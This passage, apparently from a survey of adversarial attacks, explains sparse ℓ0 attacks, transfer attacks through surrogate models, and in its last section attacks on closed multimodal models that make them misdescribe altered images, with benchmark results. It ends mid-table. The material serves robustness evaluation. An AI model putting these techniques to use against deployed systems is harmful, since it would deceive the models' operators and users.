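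A selection procedure divided a limited number of passes among seven types of attack, with at most 1,000 passes per run. Under ℓ1 it relied mainly on APGDmin. Under ℓ∞ it combined APGDmin with FMN and, at the largest budget, another method. Under ℓ2 it gave many of its passes to ALMA and PDGD and never chose DDN or FMN, although both were available. ALMA and PDGD keep a penalty like Carlini and Wagner's but adjust its weight as they run, which removes the slow outer search over c.

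These choices show which attacks complement each other but don't rank them. Scionis and colleagues left DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and FAB out of the selection. They score attacks on the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε rather than on mean distance, so their results can't be compared directly with the distances above.

### Checking a reported distance

A minimum-distance attack sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should succeed on practically every image. A lower success rate suggests that the search failed. When Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool on an ordinary MNIST network, it succeeded on only 75.4% of images. A mean distance over those successes would leave out the failures. Their median is safer because it counts each failure as the distance from the image to a plain grey one.

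Every successful perturbation gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so an evaluator can run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. On the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the mean ℓ2 distance was 0.673 for DDN alone and 0.660 for the best of DDN, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was 64.7% with DeepFool alone, 56.9% with DDN alone and 56.1% with all three.

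An evaluator can check the reported distances independently by running PGD with several restarts on a sample of images, setting ε slightly below the distance found for each image. If PGD often succeeds, the reported distances are too large.

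## Changing only a few pixels when gradients are available

PGD and the ℓ2 attacks usually change nearly every pixel by a small amount. An ℓ0 attack changes only a few pixels but can give them any colour, so the result looks more like dead pixels or specks of dirt than faint noise. ℓ0 attacks also test a different weakness, because a model can withstand one kind of change and fail badly on the other.

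### Why the pixel count is hard to minimise

A gradient method cannot directly minimise the number of changed pixels. Changing a pixel by 0.001 adds as much to the count as changing it by 0.9, so the count is flat except at zero change, where it jumps. Once a pixel has been altered, the gradient of the count is zero and does not move the optimiser towards a smaller change.

The attacker also has to decide which pixels to change. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker must still find a colour for each of the ten. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, note that finding the smallest set of pixels is NP-hard. Projection also works less well, because the allowed perturbations do not form a convex set. With a budget of ten pixels, the average of two allowed perturbations may change twenty.

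Results also depend on whether a paper counts changed pixels or changed colour values, since k changed values may touch from k/3 to k pixels. JSMA, the oldest attack below, counts values, as do Cinà and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, as do Zhong and Liu (2024) in *Sparse-PGD*. A budget of 20 pixels is much more generous than a budget of 20 values because it allows up to 60 changed values.

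### Growing a set of pixels: JSMA

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, is the few-pixel attack that defensive distillation seemed to stop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It is a targeted attack that starts with no changed pixels and adds two values at a time:

1. Compute the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel value. This table is the Jacobian.
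2. For each pair of values, add up their derivatives for the target class to get α, and their derivatives for all the other classes to get β.
3. Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, choose the one with the largest −αβ.
4. Push both values to the end of their range and start again. Stop when the network predicts the target or the number of changed values reaches a limit.

Working in pairs lets one value make up for the side effects of another. Suppose raising one value increases the target's output by 3 but also increases the other outputs by 1 in total. That value fails the test on its own because its β is positive. Raising a second value increases the target's output by 1 and lowers the other outputs by 3 in total, for a score of 3. Together they have α = 4 and β = −2, so the pair scores 8.

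On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues' JSMA reached the chosen class 97.10% of the time and took less than a second per image. It changed 4.02% of the pixel values on average, or about 32 of 784. But at every step JSMA searches over pairs of values, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of values. A digit has about 307,000 pairs, while a 299×299 colour photograph requires about 2³⁶ operations per step. Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run JSMA on ImageNet. When they removed the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell sharply.

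### Shrinking a set of pixels: the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack

Carlini and Wagner worked in the other direction. Their ℓ0 attack begins with permission to change every pixel and withdraws it one pixel at a time:

1. Run their ℓ2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed.
2. At the resulting adversarial example, multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of the attack's objective f. The size of the product estimates how much that pixel contributed.
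3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original colour and freeze it.
4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails, then return the last success.

Code should compare the absolute values of these products. Changing a helpful pixel lowers f, so its product is negative. The printed formula picks the smallest signed value, so it would freeze the most useful pixel first. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler, but Carlini and Wagner found that it left about 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

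Each round starts from the previous solution, which makes the attack about as fast as a single ℓ2 run on small images, though much slower on ImageNet. The attack chooses the constant c as the ℓ∞ version does. It never unfreezes a pixel, so it cannot correct an early mistake, and the final set may not be the smallest possible.

The table gives the mean number of pixels changed in successful attacks. The success rate was 100% in every case except JSMA on logits with the hardest MNIST targets, where it was 98%.

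| Attack | MNIST: random target | MNIST: hardest target | CIFAR-10: random target | CIFAR-10: hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 16 | 33 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA on logits | 56 | 180 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA on probabilities | 45 | 100 | 110 | 240 |

Carlini and Wagner normally count whole pixels, but they relaxed this rule when comparing their attack with attacks that count individual color values. The CIFAR-10 figures may therefore be numbers of values, but that would not explain why the first two rows differ by a factor of more than four.

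On ImageNet, their attack changed a mean of 48 pixels (about 0.05% of the image) when any wrong class would do, 410 (about 0.5%) for a random target class and 5,200 (about 6%) for the least likely class. A figure for how many pixels it takes to fool a model therefore means little unless it is reported with how the target was chosen.

### Using ℓ1 as a stand-in

Another approach replaces the pixel count with the ℓ1 norm, which gradient methods can minimize. For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ1 change that alters the classification modifies only the input value with the largest weight, unless that value reaches the end of its range. In that case, the value with the next-largest weight changes too, and so on.

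*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) bases an attack on this fact. It uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, treats the boundary as flat there, and crosses it by changing values in order of weight, largest first. In the linear example used for DeepFool, the weights are 3 and 4 and the score is 5. If the second value can move only 0.5, that removes 2 from the score, and the first value must move by 1 to remove the remaining 3. The real boundary is curved, so SparseFool repeats the process until the label changes. Its main setting, λ, moves the target point beyond the estimated boundary. A larger λ usually reduces the number of iterations but changes more pixels.

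*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that SparseFool's perturbations on MNIST were 2.9 times sparser than JSMA's, and that it ran 4.7 times faster. On ImageNet it changed 0.21% of the pixels on average and took about seven seconds per image. It did much worse on networks trained to be robust. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, it succeeded on only 56% of images, and the median perturbation altered all 3,072 values. SparseFool is a reasonable quick test of an ordinary network, but its failure on a defended one is almost no evidence that the defence works.

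The elastic-net attack, or EAD, which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues published in 2018, adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁

After each gradient step, EAD shrinks each change by β, or to zero if the change is smaller than β. With β = 0.01, a change of 0.25 becomes 0.24 and a change of 0.006 becomes 0. A larger β gives sparser perturbations. EAD succeeded on every image in the tests by Cinà and colleagues, but it often changed hundreds of values where other attacks needed a few dozen.

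Croce and Hein published an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD in 2021. According to Scionis and colleagues, who built the ℓ1 form of APGDmin from it, the main differences from the original are that it has no momentum and that each step changes only the values with the largest derivatives. At checkpoints, it also resets how many values a step may change, based on how sparse the perturbations have become.

It also projects onto the ℓ1 budget and the pixel range together. Projecting onto them separately can leave much of the budget unused. Suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.2, an update would raise them by 0.6 and 0.7, and the budget is 0.8. Projecting onto the budget first reduces the changes to 0.35 and 0.45. Clipping to the maximum pixel value of 1 then cuts the first change to 0.1, for a total of only 0.55. The exact projection gives changes of 0.1 and 0.7, which use the full budget.

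The ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD is a good choice for testing claims about ℓ1 perturbations, but it can't replace an ℓ0 attack. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change twelve values across their full range or shift nearly all 3,072 values by 1/255. Because an attack may use either kind of perturbation, you can't reliably infer from its success how many pixels it changed.

### Working with exactly k pixels: PGD0 and sparse-PGD

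To test a claim that a model is robust to changes in at most k pixels, an attack must stay within that limit. In 2019 Croce and Hein adapted PGD to this setting. Their version, PGD0, takes a gradient step, keeps the k pixels with the largest changes and restores the rest to their original values.

The projection tends to keep the first pixels chosen. For example, if the budget is two pixels and their changes have reached 0.8 and 0.7, the projection immediately cancels a 0.1 change to a better pixel, and the same thing happens at every later step. Zhong and Liu report that PGD0 often gets stuck this way.

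Their own attack, sparse-PGD, separates the question of where to change the image from the question of how. It writes the perturbation as δ = p · m, where p holds a proposed change for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 at the selected pixels and a 0 elsewhere. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Update the proposed changes p with the sign of the gradient, as in ℓ∞ PGD, and keep the pixel values valid.
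2. Update a continuous score for each pixel by following the gradient.
3. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.
4. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations and the model is still right, reset the scores at random.

One version of the attack updates the proposed changes only at the selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The other updates them at every pixel, weighted by the scores, so that a pixel already has a useful colour when it enters the mask. Zhong and Liu run both because each succeeds on some images where the other fails. They use ordinary cross-entropy and fixed step sizes because they found that momentum, adaptive steps and the DLR loss did not help under ℓ0.

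The next table gives CIFAR-10 robust accuracy at a budget of 20 pixels. The sparse-PGD column shows the lower result of the attack's two versions. The last column shows the result for Sparse-AutoAttack, Zhong and Liu's name for an ensemble of both versions and Sparse-RS, a gradient-free random search.

| Training of the network | No attack | SparseFool | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
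| Ordinary | 93.9% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6% | 54.5% | 21.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 89.8% | 55.0% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 80.7% | 65.4% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 16.9% |
| Against PGD0 | 90.0% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.5% |
| Against sparse-PGD | 89.8% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

All the attacks do well on the ordinary network, so success there doesn't show that an attack is strong enough to test a defence. The last two rows show how misleading gradients can be under ℓ0. The network trained against PGD0 kept 61.1% accuracy under that attack but only 4.5% under the ensemble. Sparse-PGD also overestimated the robustness of the network trained against it by 20 points. Zhong and Liu attribute such gaps to masked gradients and think the shape of the ℓ0 budget makes them common. An evaluator who uses sparse-PGD should therefore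 add a search that needs no gradients, particularly when the defence was trained on a similar attack.

Zhong and Liu ran each attack in the ensemble for up to 10,000 iterations, stopping early if it succeeded. On their most robust network, each version of sparse-PGD took about 45 minutes to attack 1,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with 92 minutes for SparseFool, 750 for PGD0 and 148 for the full ensemble. Sparse-PGD also works with few iterations, which made adversarial training practical with only 20 iterations per batch. In training, Zhong and Liu waited for ten unchanged iterations before resetting the scores, because frequent resets waste iterations in a short run.

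### Smoothing the count: σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues returned to the minimum-distance question and made the count itself smooth. Their attack, σ-zero, approximates the number of changed values by

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The slope is more than a thousand times steeper at a change of 0.02 than at 0.5, so gradient descent pulls small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones.

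The attack divides this sum by the number of values in the image and adds the margin, which is set to zero once the model misclassifies the image. While the model is still correct, the margin dominates and the search moves toward a misclassification. After that, only the scaled sum remains, and the search removes changes until the model classifies the image correctly again. The attack needs no constant like Carlini and Wagner's c.

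Minimizing the smooth count alone leaves many tiny nonzero changes. After every step, σ-zero sets to zero all changes below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. The threshold rises slightly when the model misclassifies the image and falls when the model is right. The step size starts at 1, enough to move the most sensitive value across its whole range, and shrinks during the run. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for every model, so the main choice left to the evaluator is the number of steps.

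The table compares σ-zero with other minimum-distance attacks at 1,000 steps, counting changed values rather than changed pixels. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image of another class and follows the decision boundary towards the original image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained: median values | Success within 24 values | Passes | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18: median values | Success within 24 values | Passes |
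|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 90 | 16.3% | 5,700 | 460 | 35.4% | 2,690 |
| FMN | 26 | 48.9% | 2,000 | 12 | 62.6% | 2,000 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 16 | 66.0% | 2,010 | 7 | 77.5% | 2,010 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 76.5% | 2,000 | 5 | 82.6% | 2,000 |

Brendel–Bethge comes closest and uses a similar number of passes, but it took 232 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero.

The medians include images that the model already misclassified, which count as zero changes, so an inaccurate model can look fragile. One ℓ∞-trained ImageNet model had a median of 3, lower than the ordinary network's 5, but σ-zero fooled it on only 87.4% of images when changing at most 50 values, compared with 95.9% for the ordinary network. Reporting clean accuracy and the whole curve avoids this confusion.

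Cinà and colleagues also ran σ-zero with fixed budgets and found it at least as strong as PGD0, sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 configurations. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, σ-zero succeeded on 77.1% of images while changing at most 24 colour values, compared with 72.5% for Sparse-RS, 66.4% for sparse-PGD and 38.2% for PGD0. These tests let the attacks change each colour value independently and gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps, while Zhong and Liu counted whole pixels and ran 10,000 steps. The results therefore favour σ-zero when the budget limits colour values, but they don't show which attack is stronger when it limits whole pixels, where sparse-PGD has the advantage of enforcing the limit directly.

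The search can also continue after a single run of σ-zero. When Scionis and colleagues divided 12,000 passes per image among ℓ0 attacks, their selection procedure allocated 8,500 to σ-zero, nearly all for random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. Most of the rest went to PDPGD, another minimum-distance attack.

### Few pixels can be conspicuous pixels

A change to only a few pixels can still be easy to see, such as a bright dot on a clear sky. Flipping twenty pixels between 0 and 1 in all three channels produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 7.7, about fifteen times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner describe their ℓ0 changes to MNIST digits as visually noticeable, unlike nearly all their ℓ2 changes. Modas and colleagues found that the sparsest changes were invisible or negligible, but that the noise could become quite perceptible as more pixels were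 changed.

An attacker who limits the size of each change as well as the number of pixels usually needs to change more pixels. Zhong and Liu tested this with changes confined to a fixed shape, which the attack could place anywhere on the image. Their network, trained on ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes), had an accuracy of 83.0% on clean images. With a circle of 208 pixels, the ensemble reduced accuracy to 8.8% when each value could change by up to 64/255, but only to 44.2% when the limit was 8/255. With a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels, accuracy fell to 2.0% even at 8/255.

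People notice changes more easily in smooth areas than in busy ones, and a uniform limit does not account for this. In the work that introduced PGD0, Croce and Hein set a separate limit for each pixel based on how much its immediate neighbours vary, using the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation. A pixel in grass can then change much more than one in a plain wall. Taking the smaller value also protects straight edges. Beside a vertical edge, for example, colours vary strongly from left to right but barely from top to bottom, so the limit stays low. GreedyFool (2020) addresses the same problem by choosing pixels using both the gradient and a map of how visible a change would be.

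These methods make sparse changes less obvious, but local variation is only a rough guide to what people notice. Attacks with such limits also test the model less severely than attacks that can change the same number of pixels without restriction, so the two sets of results belong in separate columns.

### Sharing out a budget under local limits

When each pixel has its own limit, the attacker can't put the whole budget into the best few pixels. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, studied how to divide the budget. Their perturbations may change values by 4/255 on average and any one value by at most about 12/255. These changes are far from sparse, because an attack that uses the full budget must alter at least roughly a third of the values. On CIFAR-10, the full budget allows a total change of about 48, four times the usual ℓ1 budget.

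Their method computes the gradient of the correct class's logit once, on the original image, and turns its size at each pixel into an importance map with an average of 1. It then adds a reward to the attack's loss:

λ · (1/B) Σᵢ (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ|

Here M is the importance map, B is the total budget, and a smooth function stands in for |δᵢ|. The formula rewards changes at pixels of above-average importance and penalizes changes elsewhere. The map does not alter the limits. Without the "−1", the formula would reward changes everywhere. On CIFAR-10, removing it gave a success rate of 3.9%, compared with 10.2% when no map was used.

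On ten robust models, the method's success rate was 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points higher than the best of three comparison attacks, two of them adapted from Auto-PGD. The new method put 19% to 30% of its total change in the most important tenth of the image, while those attacks spread their changes almost evenly and put about 11% there.

Knowing which pixels matter explains only part of the gain. In a test on CIFAR-10, the real importance map raised the attack's success rate from 10.2% to 19.6%, but a randomly shuffled map also raised it to 14.2%, and a reversed map to 14.5%. Much of the benefit there came from distributing the perturbation unevenly across pixels. On ImageNet, the reversed map gave no improvement, so knowing which pixels matter was more important.

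The comparison attacks were also poorly suited to a shared budget. An adapted ℓ1 Auto-PGD beat the new method on all three models where Shirian and Vadaei ran both. Its success rates were 32.6% against 18.0% on CIFAR-10, 49.2% against 32.5% on CIFAR-100, and 69.0% against 36.0% on ImageNet. ℓ1 Auto-PGD is therefore the better starting point for an evaluator with this kind of budget. The importance map may be worth adding to other attacks, but it doesn't make the changes harder to see. The main tests drew the local limits at random, regardless of texture, and the method's images scored worse on measures of visual similarity than those of the three comparison attacks.

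### Do ℓ∞-trained models resist sparse attacks?

Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks resist sparse attacks very little. Zhong and Liu tested four CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255, with clean accuracies of 85% to 92%. When the attack ensemble could change 20 pixels, their accuracy fell to between 5.3% and 6.7%. That is better than the ordinary network's 0.0%, but of little practical use. Training at 8/255 prepares a network for small shifts in every value, while a sparse attack can move a single value about 32 times as far.

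Scionis and colleagues found the same weakness under ℓ1. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, except one that failed under every norm, kept 51% to 68% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget but only 4% to 15% at an ℓ1 budget of 12. The network that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ ranked thirteenth under ℓ0.

Robustness to sparse attacks does not carry over to ℓ∞ either. A network that Zhong and Liu trained with sparse-PGD ranked first under ℓ0 but had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ at 8/255. Training against ℓ1 attacks carried over to more norms. One such network ranked third under ℓ0, first under ℓ1 and third under ℓ2, but sixteenth under ℓ∞. A network's position on an ℓ∞ leaderboard therefore does not support claims about its robustness to stickers, dead pixels or other small local changes, which needs to be tested with a sparse attack.

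## Attacking an unseen model through a substitute

The attacks so far need the target's gradients, but a transfer attack uses a surrogate's gradients instead. To measure how well this works, Szegedy and colleagues built examples for each of six small MNIST networks and counted the errors they caused on the other five. The table shows four of the networks. Size is the root-mean-square change per pixel, and the last row gives each network's error on the unaltered images.

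| Built for | Size | Error: linear, weak penalty | Error: linear, medium penalty | Error: two hidden layers | Error: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium penalty | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.9% | 9.8% |
| Two hidden layers | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 100% |
| No attack | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0.6% |

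Error on the other networks ranged from 2% to 87.1% and depended heavily on the direction of transfer. The two linear classifiers differ only in their penalty on large weights. Examples built for the one with the medium penalty fooled the other 87.1% of the time, but examples built for the other gave the medium-penalty classifier an error of only 11.7%, barely above its ordinary 10%. Size explains at least part of this, because the perturbations that transferred well were about 60% larger.

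Larger perturbations transferred better in a second experiment, in which Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of MNIST. Minimal perturbations for the first network, with an average size of 0.062, caused only 5.9% error on the second. Enlarging them to 0.1 raised the error to 43%, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. A minimum-distance attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, and the target's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. For transfer, the attacker should therefore use the whole perturbation budget or aim for a high-confidence mistake, as Carlini and Wagner did with κ = 40.

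### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one by asking the target for labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this as follows:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Submit them to the target and record the labels.
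3. Train the surrogate on these labels.
4. For each image x, compute the derivative of the surrogate's output for the recorded label, and create a new image x + λ · sign(derivative). This doubles the set.
5. Return to stage 2 with the larger set.

Stage 4 uses the queries in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, because matching the target matters most there. When Papernot and colleagues chose new images by adding Gaussian noise instead, the surrogates failed to learn.

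"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested the method on a digit classifier trained by MetaMind, an online service. The substitute's training set grew from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad to 6,400 labelled images. The substitute was only 67.00% accurate on MNIST, but FGSM examples computed on it at ε = 0.3 fooled the target 78.72% of the time. Starting from 150 real MNIST images instead raised the substitute's accuracy to 81.20% and the transfer rate to 84.24%.

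Accuracy is a poor guide to a surrogate's usefulness. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced examples that transferred as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42%. The surrogate's architecture seems to matter more than Papernot and colleagues conclude. They describe its effect as limited, but transfer at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across their nine architectures. The best was a copy of the target's architecture, and the largest drop came from removing all the convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns across the whole image.

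Because the set doubles each round, n starting images require n · 2^ρ labels after ρ rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can double the set for only the first σ rounds and then generate new images from only κ randomly chosen ones per round, which requires n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) labels. With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, that is 2,000 labels instead of 6,400. Large photographs with 1,000 possible classes would still need far more queries than digits do. Most later work therefore uses surrogates that are already trained and published, and sends the target no queries.

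### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

PGD is much stronger than FGSM on the model it attacks, but its perturbations often transfer less well. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed ImageNet examples on Inception v3 at ε = 16/255 and tried them on three other networks. These are the success rates, with ten steps for the iterated attacks:

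| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Dong and colleagues compare searching for a perturbation to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data. An iterated attack can overfit to the surrogate by following the details of its loss into small regions where that network happens to be wrong and others are not. In their experiments, transfer to other models gradually fell as the number of steps increased from one to ten.

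Their remedy was to add up the gradients of successive steps, so that no single one decides the direction:

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(mₖ₊₁))

Here m is the accumulated gradient, which starts at zero and is multiplied by μ before each new gradient is added. Dividing by ‖gₖ‖₁ keeps a step with a large gradient from dominating the sum. Suppose the scaled derivatives for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1 over three steps. The ordinary iterated attack, which is the same method with μ = 0, moves the value up, up and down. With μ = 1, the sums are 3, 5 and 4, so all three moves go up. Transfer was best with μ around 1.

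Dong and colleagues also mention that momentum might help by keeping directions steadier, which makes the perturbation larger in ℓ2. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, a value that always moves the same way ends 16 levels from its original, while one that moves up seven times and down three ends 6.4 away. FGSM also moves nearly every value by the full budget, so some of its advantage over the plain iterated attack may come from the size of its perturbation, as in the MNIST experiment. Comparisons at equal ε don't separate the effect of size from that of direction.

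### Varying the image and the surrogate

Randomly changing the image during the attack also reduces overfitting. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) transforms the current image with probability p before computing each gradient. The transformation resizes a 299×299 image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels, then pads it with zeros to 330×330, with the image at a random position. Perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions stop working under these changes, so the attack tends to find ones that still work.

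At ε = 15/255, the plain iterated attack on Inception v3 transferred to Inception v4 for 14.8% of images. Random resizing raised this to 35.5%, momentum to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%. Xie and colleagues applied resizing with probability p = 0.5. A higher value tends to improve transfer but lowers success on the surrogate, because the attack uses the untransformed image less often. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing can reduce transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained, so an evaluator with such a surrogate should compare results with and without resizing.

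The translation-invariant method (TIM) approximates the average gradient over many slightly shifted copies of the image. It computes one gradient and smooths it with a Gaussian filter before taking the step, which avoids a separate pass for each copy. This works because shifting the input of a convolutional network shifts its gradient in nearly the same way, so the average is close to a blurred version of a single gradient.

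Using several surrogates addresses overfitting most directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, proposed attacking an ensemble, since a perturbation that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They averaged the models' probabilities. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead:

z(x) = Σₖ wₖ zₖ(x), with weights wₖ that add up to 1

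With three surrogates, running the momentum attack on their combined logits fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaged probabilities and 81.9% for averaged losses. The best result with a single surrogate was 69.8%. Three networks trained on adversarial examples from several other models were harder to fool. Even with six surrogates, the attack succeeded against them on between 23.3% and 40.3% of images.

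### Transfer attacks under common settings

Papers on transfer often compare their attacks with weak ones, which makes their own gains look larger. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed over a hundred attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and tested many of them under shared settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, a step size of 1.6/255 and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The usual surrogate was ResNet-50. The targets were three other convolutional networks, five defences and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare all the patches with one another.

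The next table lists the best untargeted attack in each of the benchmark's six families, with the plain momentum attack for comparison. ViT, the original vision transformer, was usually the hardest undefended model to attack.

| Family | Best attack | How it works | Average success | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | MI-FGSM | adds up gradients | 38.3% | 14.5% |
| Gradient methods | MEF | seeks regions where the loss stays high at nearby images | 77.5% | 68.4% |
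| Image transformations | OPS | combines transformations with random perturbations | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Other losses | BFA | attacks features inside the network | 71.6% | 52.7% |
| Trained generators | LTP | trains a second network to produce perturbations | 75.1% | 53.5% |
| Changes to the surrogate | DRA | retrains it so its gradients follow the data distribution | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Ensembles | MBA | samples many versions of the surrogate's weights | 74.1% | 53.7% |

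Attacks that transform the image or change the surrogate have the highest average success rates, but the averages include success on the surrogate itself, which is near 100% for most attacks. Without the surrogate, the average for plain momentum falls from 38.3% to 33.1%. The ensemble averages include four surrogates. On the adversarially trained target, even the weakest attacks have a success rate of about 40%, probably because the measure also counts images that this model misclassifies without any attack.

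Several published improvements disappear under these conditions. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby images, averaged 52.7%. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached only 36.3% and 39.9%, and AI-FGTM did worse than plain momentum. MaskBlock, a recent transformation method, averaged 41.8%, while the random resizing of Xie and colleagues averaged 49.6%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights work better than equal weights in an ensemble, but their results give little support for this, and equal weights are a sensible default. Equal weights averaged 66.8%. Of the methods they cite as better, AdaEA averaged slightly higher, at 67.1%, but SVRE averaged 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%.

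TIM's average of 38.8% is almost the same as plain momentum's 38.3%, but the averages hide differences between the two attacks. TIM was much stronger against DiffPure, a defence that cleans the image with a generative model (32.3% versus 13.3%), and weaker on three of the four transformers, all but ViT.

The benchmark also fixes the number of steps but not the number of passes through the model. Attacks that average gradients over many copies of the image do far more computation per step. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report this computation in future papers and save the adversarial images as ordinary image files before testing them.

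### Convolutional networks, transformers and chosen classes

Perturbations computed on ResNet-50 transfer much better to other convolutional networks than to transformers. The plain momentum attack fooled the three convolutional targets on 37% to 58% of images and the four transformers on 15% to 28%. The size of the gap depends on the attack, since OPS fooled every undefended target on more than 90% of images.

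The gap is smaller when the surrogate is a transformer. With ViT as the surrogate, TGR, an attack designed for transformers, fooled the convolutional networks on 58% to 80% of images and the other transformers on 61% to 75%. This doesn't prove that transformers are better surrogates in general, because the attacks differed as well as the surrogates. An evaluator who doesn't know the target's architecture should include both kinds of network in the ensemble.

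Making the target choose a particular wrong class is much harder than causing any misclassification. Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily between ImageNet networks, though with a very large average distortion of about 23 levels out of 255. Targeted examples generated from a single network almost never made another network predict the chosen class. When they generated targeted examples from an ensemble of networks instead, many transferred, including to Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know.

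The benchmark shows the same contrast, although its targeted attacks ran for 300 steps. The equal-weight ensemble fooled the four transformers on 32% to 68% of images when any mistake counted, but on less than 1% when the model had to predict the chosen class. L2T, which learns which transformations to apply at each step, had the best targeted result. It averaged 56.6%, with 41.5% on ViT, but no more than 2.9% on four of the five defences. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, yet it beat every method built for targeted ones. Wang and colleagues overlook this in their discussion. A low targeted transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to fool.

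### From public encoders to closed multimodal models

Multimodal models take both images and text as input. Most first pass the image through an encoder, which turns it into lists of features, and many use a public encoder or one much like it. The weights of the leading commercial models are private, but an attacker can use public encoders as substitutes.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested whether attacks built on substitute models can make closed models misdescribe images. Their attack, IAU-FOA, changes a source image so that its features resemble those of an unrelated target image. It matches the features of the whole image and of ten groups of patches, giving less weight to groups without a good counterpart. It runs for 300 steps on five public encoders at ε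 = 16/255, varying the brightness and colour balance.

They asked each closed model to describe the altered image in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then compared this description with the same model's description of the target image, and a similarity score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In August 2026, they ran 1,000 image pairs on five commercial models that were recent at the time, and compared IAU-FOA with two earlier attacks:

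| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
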